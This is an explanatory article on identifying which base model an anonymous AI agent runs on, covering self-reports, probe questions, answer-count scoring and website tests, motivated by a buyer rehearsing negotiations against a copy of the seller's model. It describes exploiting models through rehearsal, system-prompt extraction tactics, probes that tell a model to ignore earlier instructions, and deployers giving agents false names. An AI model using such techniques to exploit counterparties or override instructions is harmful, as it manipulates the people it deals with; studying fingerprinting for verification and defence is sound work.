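# Identifying which base model an anonymous AI counterparty runs on

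## Why the model behind an agent matters and what it means to identify it

An AI agent is software in which a language model reads messages, decides what to do next and acts through tools, for example by sending an offer, filling in a form or placing an order. The person or company that sets the agent up, its deployer, seldom tells the other side which model it runs on. Model identification, which researchers also call fingerprinting, is the attempt to find out from the outside. A fingerprint is a repeatable pattern in an agent's words, actions or technical traces that sets one model apart from others. *AdaptPrint* (2026) contrasts it with a watermark, which a developer puts into a model or its outputs on purpose. Identification has become a practical problem as agents have spread. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) cites a count by the bot-detection company DataDome of more than 6.6 billion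 agent requests in a single month of the second quarter of 2026.

### A buyer who can rehearse

Suppose a manufacturer's agent wants to buy a part from a seller's agent but doesn't know which model the seller's agent runs on. The buyer will pay up to 63 dollars and does not know that the part costs the seller 43. If the buyer identifies the model, it can pay for access to it, give it plausible seller's instructions, and practice the negotiation in private. It tries an opening offer of 46 dollars with a friendly message, then 46 with a deadline, then 51, perhaps twenty times each, and records each outcome. The copy has no memory of earlier rounds. The buyer then starts the real negotiation with the opening that worked best, which the seller's agent has not seen before.

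A buyer who knows which model an AI negotiator runs on can practise on a copy, which is impossible with a human negotiator. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and many deployers build on the same weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and anyone with an account can query a closed one through its provider. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), which presents a method for identifying models by asking them chosen questions, points out that working on a copy also lowers the risk of detection, since the trials never touch the target's own service. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) observes that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or inspect its code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) formally models a situation in which one player can pay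 to simulate another. Because models choose their words partly at random, a copy shows the buyer which replies are likely but not which one the negotiator will give.

An opponent can earn much more from a fixed model after practising against it. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had an automated opponent practise against six models, one at a time, in a game where two players split 100 units and each bears a private cost of 30. During practice, a search varied the opponent's instructions, played a batch of games with each version and kept the versions that earned most. The opponent's profit rose from 20 to 22 units before practice, about what an even split leaves, to between 39 and 65 afterwards. The 65 came against GPT-OSS-120B and implies that the opponent took 95 of the 100 units, leaving the target 25 units short of its own cost. GPT-5.2 conceded least, though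 with 20 games per model that estimate is loose. Wang and colleagues practised and tested on the same fixed target, so their results measure the gain from practising against an exact copy, which a buyer who knows only the counterparty's model doesn't have.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had their agent rehearse during the negotiation itself, in a game with the same 43 and 63 as above. At each turn, the agent generated five candidate moves, simulated how the opponent would respond to each, and chose the one with the best simulated outcome. As both buyer and seller, it earned more than the same model did without rehearsal, though the gains were slight for Claude Sonnet 4 and large for Qwen3. The simulated opponent was a language model that read transcripts of earlier rounds and imitated the real opponent, so the method required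 repeated play but no knowledge of the opponent's model.

Their paper also has a theorem that shows why a faithful copy matters. If a plan is optimal against the copy, its shortfall against the real opponent is at most the sum of the copy's errors over the opponent's turns. The error at each turn is the largest gap between copy and original in the probability of any set of replies. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 at each of five turns limits the shortfall to 0.10. An error of 0.2 at each turn raises the limit to 1, which is uninformative because it covers the whole payoff range.

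However, an agent that understands the other side can still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that received the other side's preferences had a fairly accurate picture of them by mid-negotiation, yet the agreed price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much the agents cared about price. Rehearsal probably avoids some of this problem, because the buyer keeps whichever offer did best in trials and doesn't need to reason from preferences.

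Knowing the counterparty's model is of some use even to a buyer who doesn't rehearse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a model's capability tier governed how much of the available value procurement agents realised, and how reliably they avoided contracts that left them worse off. Sellers can also use knowledge of the buyer's model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed shopping agents the same eight fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it only about 25% of the time. When a seller's agent rewrote a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the product gained an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buyer's model.

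Identifying the model is useful for more than bargaining. Customers use it to check whether a provider serves the model it sells, and attackers use it to choose the malicious instructions that work best on a particular model. Defenders want to use it to trace intrusions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes one campaign in which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 could name the attacker's model and software only because the attacker had left logs and configuration files exposed.

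### The layers of a deployed agent

The language model is one layer of a deployed agent. In what follows, the base model is the released model in a particular version, before the deployer's own changes. (Engineers also use the term for a model without instruction training, which is a different thing.)

| Layer | What it is | What an observer gains by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed | A model to run as a copy |
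| Version | The particular release, often with a date in its name | A copy that matches current behaviour |
| Fine-tune | Further training on new data, by the deployer or a third party | A warning that the public model may be a poor copy |
| System prompt | The deployer's instructions, placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the other party | The agent's goals, limits and perhaps its lowest price |
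| Sampling settings | Controls such as temperature, which govern how much chance enters the choice of words | How widely the replies will scatter |
| Harness | The software that gives the model tools, passes on results and carries out its actions | What the agent can do and what its model gets to read |
| Serving system | The provider's machines and software, which callers reach at an address called an endpoint | Little about conduct, but useful traces such as speed |

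An agent's configuration is everything the deployer sets around the base model, including any documents the agent retrieves. The buyer in the example can obtain the weights and the version on the open market. But the seller's lowest price is in the system prompt, which no provider sells, so the buyer has to guess it or rehearse with several guesses.

Version should have its own row because small updates can reverse a model's behaviour. Allouah and colleagues found that the preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a page, while the official release favoured those in the top row. A seller who had moved a product to the bottom row to suit the preview would have had it in the wrong place for the official release. The harness should also be identified separately because it can cut off a slow command, or mask a password before the model reads it, and an outsider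 may attribute the result to the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues therefore infer model and harness separately.

### Which question the observer is asking

"Which model is this?" can mean several questions, and an answer to one may be useless for another. The broadest is which family the model belongs to, such as GPT, Claude or Llama. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes family from size and specific version, and tests only whether models can recognise one another's family.

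Identifying a model's exact version is harder than identifying its family. Yan and colleagues' system replaces a website's usual check that a visitor is human with multiple-choice questions, then compares the visiting agent's answers with those of 25 known models. With ten questions, it mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of trials and made the reverse mistake in 4.6%. These mix-ups made up about nine in ten of its errors on the two models, so it almost always got their family right. That would be enough for a market researcher, but might not be for a buyer who needs a faithful copy.

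In verification, a provider claims to be running model X, and the customer checks whether that is true. The customer needs a reference profile (a stored record of known behaviour) only for X. If the check shows that the model is not X, the customer still doesn't know which model is running. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) divides methods into keyed verification, which looks for a secret signal, and attribution by similarity. Someone negotiating with an anonymous agent has no key, so they have to use similarity.

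Identifying a model can also mean establishing its lineage, or which models it was made from. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested whether suspect models derived from a given base model, using five base models and around 700 suspects. If a seller's agent runs on a fine-tuned version of model X, it is correct to say that its model derives from X but is not X itself.

An observer may also want to know whether this is the same configured agent as last time. Two shops can run the same version under different instructions, and one shop can keep its instructions while it changes models. The method of Liu and colleagues learns from past rounds, so whether the agent is the same matters much more to it than which model the agent runs on.

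Any of these questions can be closed-set, where the observer assumes the answer is among known candidates, or open-set, where "none of these" is a possible answer. Observers need the open-set form for real counterparties.

### What the observer can see

Researchers first classify methods by how much access to the model they need. White-box methods use weights or internal activations, grey-box methods use the probabilities a model assigns to each token (the unit of text it reads and writes), and black-box methods use only its responses. A counterparty nearly always has only black-box access, but the degree of that access varies.

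Free questioning is the most favorable setting for the observer, which can send any probe (a question on which models differ) and repeat it in fresh conversations as often as its resources allow. A buyer in a negotiation has only one conversation. It can slip in a question or two, but it cannot start again, and an odd question may alert the other side. Both are active identification because the observer chooses what to ask the model.

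A website often sees only which pages an agent opens, which forms it fills in, and how long it takes between clicks. Identification is passive if the website only observes. Pasquini and colleagues call an observer "blind" if it sees the effects of an agent's tool use but none of its text replies. A blind observer can still draw out evidence because it controls the agent's surroundings. For example, their decoy services withhold a credential until the agent writes something such as a change record, and the wording of that record is evidence of the model. Yan and colleagues likewise deliver their multiple-choice test through the agent's task rather than a chat window.

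Two more sources of information lie outside the conversation. An endpoint's paying customers see billing metadata, especially the number of tokens they were charged for a text, which depends on how the model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. Someone who carries the network traffic may see the size and timing of messages even when encryption hides their content. The buyer in the example would normally have neither for the seller's agent.

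An observer with poor access to the target can still learn the candidates well by questioning every public model beforehand, without time pressure, and storing the profiles. Yan and colleagues put the cost of profiling one more model for their test at roughly $4.50 to $17.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of trials in which a method gives the right answer. It means little unless compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 4% for 25 equally common candidates. *Say Shibboleth* reports about 90% accuracy in telling apart 15 models and 92% in telling apart four harnesses. The 90% result is more impressive because chance is under 7% for the models and 25% for the harnesses.

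For yes-or-no questions, two error rates matter more than overall accuracy. False rejection is the share of genuine cases that a test rejects, and false acceptance is the share of non-genuine cases that it accepts. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 seller agents, 100 of which run on model X, and a test for X has 5% false rejection and 10% false acceptance. The test accepts 95 of the 100 genuine agents and 90 of the other 900. It is right in 905 cases out of 1,000, only five more than if it answered "not X" every time. Of the 185 agents it accepts, only 51% run on X, so a buyer who rehearsed on X after each positive result would be practising against the wrong model almost half the time. If 500 of the agents ran on X, about 90% of those the same test accepted would be genuine.

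Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. With 20 models on file and five unknown ones, Yan and colleagues first set their test to wrongly reject known models about 1% of the time, and it caught unknown models 79.7% of the time. At a setting of 10%, it caught them 94.5% of the time, but correct identification of the known models fell from 98.6% to 89.8%. The right setting depends on which error does more harm. For a buyer, false acceptance is worse, because it enters the talks with an opening tuned to a different model. If it wrongly rejects the true model, it loses a chance to rehearse and bargains as it would have without the test. For a customer auditing a provider, false rejection is worse, because it accuses an honest company of substitution.

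## What models say about their own identity

The buyer in the earlier example could ask the seller's agent which model it runs on. The question is easy to ask in almost any conversation, but the answer is weak evidence. A model has no label in its weights that it can look up. It answers questions about itself as it answers any others, from patterns learned in training and from the text in front of it, including the system prompt, and either source can lead it to give the wrong name.

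### How often the answer is right

Yan and colleagues asked 25 recent models "What model are you?" through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call a model. They asked each model ten times and sorted the 250 answers by hand.

| What the answer named | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series only | 32 | 12.8% |
| The right vendor or family only | 109 | 43.6% |
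| Another model from the same vendor | 26 | 10.4% |
| A different vendor | 63 | 25.2% |

All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3, which were right every time. The other 23 models never gave their exact name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in all ten trials, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten. Consistency is therefore no sign of truth. (Yan and colleagues treated the model named in the API request as the true one, so if a provider had quietly served something else, they would have marked a correct answer as false.)

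The same data are much more useful if the buyer only wants to know who made the model. Across all rows but the last, 187 of the 250 answers (75%) pointed to the right vendor, which is far better than guessing among the ten families tested. The vendor's name is still little help to someone who needs a faithful copy of the model, because four different Qwen models answered only "Qwen" in 39 of 40 trials.

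Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, found a similar rate, with 11 of 41 commercial models (27%) misidentifying their developer. The similarity may be a coincidence. Zheng and colleagues were trying to extract system prompts, with tactics such as role-play and appeals to authority, so 27% isn't the error rate for a plain question. Six of their models were also community fine-tunes, which may repeat the name of the model they came from, and that error would help a buyer identify the base model.

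False names are not new. In *LLMmap*, which covered 42 models in 2024, Pasquini and colleagues found only one, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, that gave its exact version. They listed 14 models that claimed to be something else, and eight of those named OpenAI or one of its products at least some of the time. Some examples:

| Model | Developer | What it claimed to be, or to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
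| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| falcon-40b-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| gemma-1.1-2b-it | Google | Jasper, Codex or Google Assistant |
| DeciLM-7B-instruct | Deci | MOSS, from Fudan University's language lab |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral, another Cohere model |

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models with 77 questions about identity and found that seven of them (26%) were confused about their own. They stopped questioning a model at its first false statement, so the 26% is the share of models that made at least one false statement, however rarely. Yan and colleagues instead counted wrong answers, and found that 36% of all answers named the wrong model, including the 25% that named a different vendor. Because the two studies measured different things, comparing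 them can't show whether models have improved since.

When an agent refuses to name its model, the obvious response is to ask indirectly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tried this on 16 models with 12 hand-written prompts. One prompt asked the model to complete the opening line of a museum exhibit about itself, and another asked which organisation a film detective would accuse of having made it. If the model dodged, a second model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last, and a third model judged the conversation. Each prompt ran ten times, but text-only models got only the nine without images.

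The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0 to 82%. It was at or near zero for GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B, and highest for MiniMax-M2.5, whose share rises to 96% if hedged and role-played claims are included. I would not rely on the exact figures.

Nobody labelled the conversations by hand, and when Krishna and Jain checked a subset, they found that the judge had been inconsistent in classifying false claims as direct or hedged. They also didn't test a plain question for comparison, so the results don't show how much the indirect wording added. A model that names Google in a detective story may just be continuing the fiction, so a buyer has no reason to trust that name more than the answer to a plain question.

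### Why models give false names

A name assigned in the system prompt can cause a model to misidentify itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. The words included pronouns such as "me" and "mine" and their opposites, such as "they" and "theirs". When one line of the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it sorted 98 to 99% of these pronouns as if it were GPT. The share fell to 6% when the line identified it as Gemini and to 0.1% when the line identified it as Claude. Each condition had 240 queries.

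Giving a model another name in the prompt doesn't always completely change how it identifies itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted 81% of the words as Gemini when the prompt named it correctly, and still 44% when the prompt called it ChatGPT.

Lehr and colleagues also found that the system prompts of the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude web apps name the model in their opening lines. When ChatGPT correctly identifies itself in a browser, the answer may therefore come from the system prompt. An agent built through an API has such a line only if its deployer writes one, and the deployer can use a brand name or a deliberately false name.

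A model can also repeat a name supplied in the question. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of which had been assigned an identity, which version of Claude they were, both readily answered Claude 2.0. Lehr and colleagues describe this confusion as a trait of models that don't reason before answering, so newer reasoning models may resist it better. Even so, a buyer shouldn't put a candidate's name in the question.

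The other causes, including timing, are inferred. Developers train a model on text collected before its release, when they may not have settled its name and few public pages mention it. Unless they add examples that state the name, an older model from the same company is a natural guess. This would explain why GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in cases that Li and colleagues collected, and perhaps the 26 answers in Yan and colleagues' test that named a sibling. But neither study traced a false name to this cause.

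Training text also contains other models' descriptions of themselves. A model trained on many transcripts in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT may learn to introduce itself the same way. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese training text contained many of Wenxin's answers. They also cite iFlytek, a Chinese company whose Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. iFlytek blamed training data that many developers share, though it had an obvious interest in that explanation.

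Some developers deliberately train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Pasquini and colleagues say, without testing it, that this is the usual reason models give false names. They cite SOLAR and openchat_3.5, which both identified themselves as OpenAI models. Krishna and Jain looked for traces of distillation but call their results correlational.

These last two causes are hard to tell apart, because ChatGPT's answers can reach a new model through deliberate distillation or through an ordinary web crawl. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that misidentified themselves, including how often each part of speech appeared. The outputs differed substantially, and they concluded that the false names were hallucinations and that no model was copying another. Their comparison is good evidence against a simple relabelling of someone else's model, but weaker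 evidence against distillation, since a model could learn another's name and still write differently. For the same reason, Claude Sonnet 5's answer is no evidence that it descends from GPT-5.

### What a self-report is worth

How far a claim should move the buyer depends on how often the named model gives that name, and how often other models do. Call the model N. Bayes' rule says:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claims N, if it is N) ÷ P(claims N, if it is not N)

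Suppose the buyer starts with a 10% probability that the agent runs on N, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that N gives its own name 60% of the time. The answer then depends almost entirely on the false claims:

| Share of other agents that claim to be N | Ratio | Probability after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 | 93% |
| 5% | 12 | 57% |
| 20% | 3 | 25% |

The rates in this example are invented. In Krishna and Jain's tests, most models that named a false developer chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so a claim to be a GPT model is probably weaker evidence than a claim to be a model that few others name.

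Asking the counterparty again which model it is adds little evidence. If model N and the models that falsely claim to be N all give the same name every time, a second answer of "N" is equally likely from any of them, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

A false name can still identify a model if the observer has recorded which models claim it. Suppose an agent says it is gpt-4o-mini. Before asking, the buyer gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a probability of 8%, the real gpt-4o-mini 4%, and all other models together 88%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this claim in all ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate of about 75% or higher. This example assumes a rate of 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 50% for the real gpt-4o-mini, and 1% for the others. Multiplying each starting probability by its rate gives 0.072, 0.020 and 0.0088. Rescaled to add up to one, these give a probability of 71%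 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20% for gpt-4o-mini, so a buyer who took the claim at face value would probably have rehearsed against the wrong model.

Pasquini and colleagues use self-reports as one signal among several. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly identified themselves as Phi, so the false name distinguished it from closely related models. Google's Gemma models declined to answer, using a sentence about protecting their architecture that no other tested model produced. Models often made up answers to questions about the size of their training set or the date of their last update, but the made-up answers differed between models.

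This kind of fingerprint fails when the deployer assigns the model a name, because the model gives that name instead of its usual false one. Pasquini and colleagues found that "Who created you?" held up better than "What's your name?" when the system prompt changed, so it is the better choice for a buyer who can ask only one question. An update can also remove the fingerprint. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of direct false claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same correct introduction, so an observer who still expected it to name OpenAI would have wrongly ruled out Spark.

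## Identifying a model from its answers to chosen questions

To identify the model behind an unknown agent, the observer records how known models answer a set of questions, puts the same questions to the agent, and picks the model whose answers match best. Any question that models answer differently is useful, and most such questions have nothing to do with identity. A deployer can easily tell its agent to give a false name, but few deployers will think to tell it how to answer a request such as "Name a reptile." Even a false name helps if the observer knows which models give it.

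### What makes a good probe

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues ask two things of a probe q. Different models should answer it differently, and a single model should answer it in much the same way whatever its configuration. If d measures the distance between two answers, the demands concern these two averages:

difference between models = average of d(answer of v to q, answer of v′ to q), over pairs of models v and v′

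variation within a model = average of d(answer to q under s, answer to q under s′), over pairs of configurations s and s′

A good probe draws different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model each time. Many ordinary questions fail one of these requirements, and *AdaptPrint* gives an example of each failure. Different models tend to give much the same answer when asked who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer distinguishes hardly any of them. A request for a romantic poem fails because the same model may write a very different poem each time.

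Requests that models refuse, such as how to build a bomb, are useful because the wording of the refusal differs between versions and a deployer's instructions rarely change it. Pasquini and colleagues also use ethical questions with an obvious answer, such as "Is racism wrong?", and greetings that mix English, French and Spanish, where the language of the reply is a clue. A system prompt easily changes the answers to questions about identity, so when they ask these, they also tell the model to ignore earlier instructions. This raised accuracy by 4% in one case.

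Strings of random characters separated models poorly on their own. They could still improve a set of probes, because a question that is useless for most models may separate two that the other questions can't. Pasquini and colleagues therefore chose their probes as a set. They collected about 50 candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and chose eight using a greedy search, which builds a set one step at a time.

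LLMmap interprets the answers with a trained classifier. An existing text-embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network with about 8 million parameters uses the eight question-answer pairs to pick one of 42 model versions. The training data came from simulated applications that combined the 42 models with a range of system prompts, sampling settings and prompting techniques. LLMmap identified the right version more than 95% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random guessing.

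This was a strong result for 2024, but adding a model means retraining the classifier. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that avoids retraining by reducing a model's answers to a stored signature, which the observer compares with the signatures of known models. With either version, it is hard to tell which answers led to the identification.

The probes are also conspicuous. When *AdaptPrint* ran the eight questions through two commonly used filters, a Meta model that detects prompt injection flagged three and an OpenAI tool that detects jailbreak attempts flagged four. A buyer who asks a seller's agent how to build a bomb may learn something about the model, but the question will probably end the negotiation early.

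### Counting answers

In a simpler method, the observer asks each known model the same harmless question many times, counts how often each answer appears, and later checks which model's counts best fit the unknown agent's answers. This method needs no trained classifier.

Yan and colleagues asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red in 20 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.6-Luna picked blue in 20 of 20. To turn such counts into probabilities, they add one to the count of every option:

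P(option, given the model) = (times the model chose it + 1) ÷ (number of trials + number of options)

With seven colours and 20 trials, the probability that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers "red" is 21/27, or 78%. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 1/27, or about 4%. If an unknown agent answers "red", the likelihood ratio is therefore 21 to 1 in favour of DeepSeek-V4-Flash over GPT-5.6-Luna. By Bayes' rule, an observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give DeepSeek-V4-Flash a probability of 95%. However, Qwen-3.7-Flash also picked red 20 times out of 20, so this question can't distinguish it from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

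Without the added count, any option that a model never chose in 20 trials would have a probability of zero. One stray answer would then rule out the right model, however well its other answers fitted. The added count also limits the weight of a single answer. The ratio can't exceed 21 to 1 after 20 trials, or 51 to 1 after 50.

The observer combines several answers by multiplying their probabilities. Yan and colleagues give counts for two more questions, each with six options and 20 trials per model. One asks for an African animal and the other for a shape for a board-game token. Suppose an agent answers "lion" and "cone":

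| Model | P("lion") | P("cone") | Product | Probability if all four were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4/26 | 20/26 | 80/676 | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21/26 | 1/26 | 21/676 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1/26 | 1/26 | 1/676 | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/26 | 1/26 | 1/676 | 1% |

"Lion" alone points to Kimi K2.6, which chose it every time. But Kimi K2.6 never chose the cone, while Gemini 3.7 Flash chose it 19 times and had picked the lion occasionally, so together the two answers favour Gemini 3.7 Flash by about 4 to 1. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. The ranking is the same, and the model with the highest sum wins:

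score(model) = sum over all answers of log P(answer, given the model)

### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the answers' probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent once the model is known. Answers from separate conversations under the same known settings are nearly independent. But an unknown agent has an unknown system prompt, which can affect all of its answers at once. If a seller's agent works for a safari company, its instructions may change its choice of animal, country and hat together. Multiplying would then count that influence three times. The right model may still rank first, but the observer should be suspicious of odds as high as a million to one.

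Answers can also affect one another when the observer asks several questions together. Yan and colleagues put ten questions in one request and scored the answers against profiles made from questions asked separately. Accuracy among seven models was 87% after one request and 73% after two, when the method misidentified one model every time. The test had only 70 trials, but the additional evidence should not have lowered accuracy.

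They then built new profiles from the same batches of ten, and accuracy rose to 98.7% after one request and 99.7% after two. Both versions multiplied the answers in the same way, so the problem came mainly from models choosing differently when they see the questions together.

A buyer with a single conversation would more likely ask one question at a time. In that format, with the earlier questions and answers still in the context, identification using the original profiles was 89% accurate after 10 questions, 94% after 20 and 100% after 30.

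### Forty everyday questions

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used counting on a larger scale and without multiple-choice options. Nearly all of his 96 questions have the form "Name a color. Reply with one word only." He asked 94 models each question eight times, without a system prompt, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers.

Models often agree on such questions, but each model's unusual answers are consistent. When asked to name a smell, for example, most models say "lavender", but a model that says "petrichor" will tend to say it again. To test the method, Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers, built the model's profile from the other six, and repeated this until he had held back every answer once. He drew the sets of questions at random.

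| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Right family, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% |

Random guessing would be correct 1.1% of the time, so even five questions provide a lot of information. Accuracy depends mostly on the total number of answers. Asking 40 questions once was slightly more accurate than asking 20 questions twice, which suggests a new question is a little more useful than a repeat.

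The table also shows that with ten answers, about four in five misidentifications were to the wrong family. As the number of answers grew, more of the remaining errors were within the correct family, and with all 96 questions every error was. An observer who has asked only a few questions therefore shouldn't assume that a wrong identification at least gets the family right.

The answers that Parikh held back came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could have made the task easier than a real one. To check, he had 14 of the models answer 31 of the questions again on a later day, twice each, and the method picked the right model from all 94 profiles 98% of the time. He also queried ten models through another host, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded his guesses before looking at the key. He identified all ten using every question and eight using only the best 20.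 Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect score runs from 69% to 100%.

### Choosing which questions to ask

An observer with a limited number of questions can do better than picking them at random. Parikh used a greedy search, adding at each step the question that most raised the probability assigned to the true model. He chose questions using half of each model's answers and scored them on the other half, because a set of questions will look too good when scored on the answers used to choose it.

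| Questions, each asked twice | Accuracy with random questions | Accuracy with selected questions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% | 23.2 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% | 13.6 |
| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% | 10.1 |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 4.4 |

Selecting questions helps most when only a few can be asked. The search did not find one best list, though: when Parikh swapped the halves and ran it again, only four of the first ten questions were the same (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile). Many questions give similar information, so small chance differences in the data determine which ones the search picks. The advantage will probably also be smaller for models not used in the selection.

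An API customer can send whatever it likes, so asking forty one-word questions is easy, but asking that many in a negotiation would be absurd. A buyer could perhaps work in two or three, which would rule out some models but not identify the counterparty's model with certainty.

### Choosing how to score the answers

Parikh also compared the likelihood score with two alternatives on the same answers. One counts how many of the agent's answers match each model's most common answer. The other measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the agent's answer frequencies and those in each profile, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no answer in common. With 40 questions, each asked once, the likelihood score identified 92% of models, counting matches 76%, and the distance 65%.

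The differences make sense because counting favourites ignores occasional answers, such as Gemini's lion in the example above, which can distinguish two similar models. A distance between frequencies needs enough answers to estimate those frequencies. One answer per question is far too few, so this comparison is not evidence against using the distance when there are many answers.

The amount added to each count also matters. Parikh adds 0.1 and found that adding one instead would lower accuracy by about five percentage points. His profiles held only six answers per question during testing. With one added to each count, an answer could favor a model that always gave it over a model that never did by at most 7 to 1. With 0.1, the limit is 61 to 1. Adding one probably discards too much of the evidence from six consistent answers. It should do less harm to Yan and colleagues' profiles, which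 hold 50 answers per question.

### A test that a website can give

A website can require a visiting agent to answer questions before serving the page it requested, as CAPTA does. In Yan and colleagues' main example, an agent asks a weather service for a forecast and must answer a set of multiple-choice questions before the service sends it. Agents on four popular harnesses, running seven models, all completed the test without refusing a question.

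The method has four stages, and most of the work happens before any agent arrives.

**Ranking the questions.** Two language models wrote questions, of which 275 remained after duplicates were removed. The wording strongly affects the answers. Four models chose the lion every time when asked for the "most iconic symbol of Africa", but gave mostly different answers when asked simply to choose an African animal. Yan and colleagues therefore wanted neutral questions with many reasonable answers.

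Testing every question on every model would have been expensive, so they used a shortcut. Seven models each wrote possible answers to every question, and the questions received a diversity score:

diversity = 1 − average, over the reasonable options, of the share of models that wrote the option

The score is 0 if all seven models wrote the same options, and reaches its maximum of 6/7, or 0.86, if no two models wrote the same one. Models that write different options should also choose differently, and the results support this. The five top-ranked questions had an average score of 0.79, and a single answer to one of them identified the right model among seven 47% of the time. The figure was 30% for the five lowest-ranked questions, which all scored 0, and would be 14% by chance.

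**Removing popular options.** An option that several models favor can hide differences between them. Offered seven shapes for a board-game token, four models each chose the meeple, a small wooden figure, in 20 of 20 trials. After Yan and colleagues removed the meeple, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash the cone, and Kimi K2.6 the car.

One of their measures shows how much this helped. It is the accuracy that an observer can expect from a single answer when all models are equally likely:

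expected accuracy = (1 ÷ number of models) × sum, over the options, of the highest probability that any model gives the option

While the meeple was available, the sum was 1 and the expected accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing. Without the meeple, the highest probabilities were 0.95 for the knight, 1 for the thimble, 0.95 for the cone, 1 for the car and 0.05 for the cube. These add up to 3.95, which gives an expected accuracy of 99%.

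The program can't try every combination, because 30 options allow about a billion subsets. Instead, a language model proposes which options to remove. It receives only code numbers and frequencies, so the meaning of the options can't influence its choice. The program then tests the shorter list and keeps it if at least two of three measures improve: expected accuracy, the amount of information an answer gives about the model being identified, and how strongly each model favours a single option.

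The last of these is closest to the stability Pasquini and colleagues wanted, but it measures whether a model answers consistently under identical conditions, while they wanted the answer to stay consistent when the configuration changes.

Pruning raised the average accuracy of a single question from 47% to 67% across 30 questions. One question went from 17%, barely better than guessing, to 83%. A simpler program that removed options by fixed rules reached 56% on five questions, compared with 74% for the language model on the same five.

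The profile of each of the 25 candidate models comes from asking it all 30 finished questions about 50 times each. Adding a new model requires only this stage, with no new questions or retraining. The options always appear in the same order, so a model's tendency to pick options near the top becomes part of its profile.

**Matching.** The service adds up the log-likelihoods of the visiting agent's answers, as described above, and picks the model with the highest total.

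| Questions | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the hardest model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.7% | 64.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| 10 | 99.0% | 93.4% (Grok 4.5) |
| 15 | 99.6% | 96.7% (Grok 4.6) |
| 20 | 99.9% | 98.8% (Grok 4.6) |

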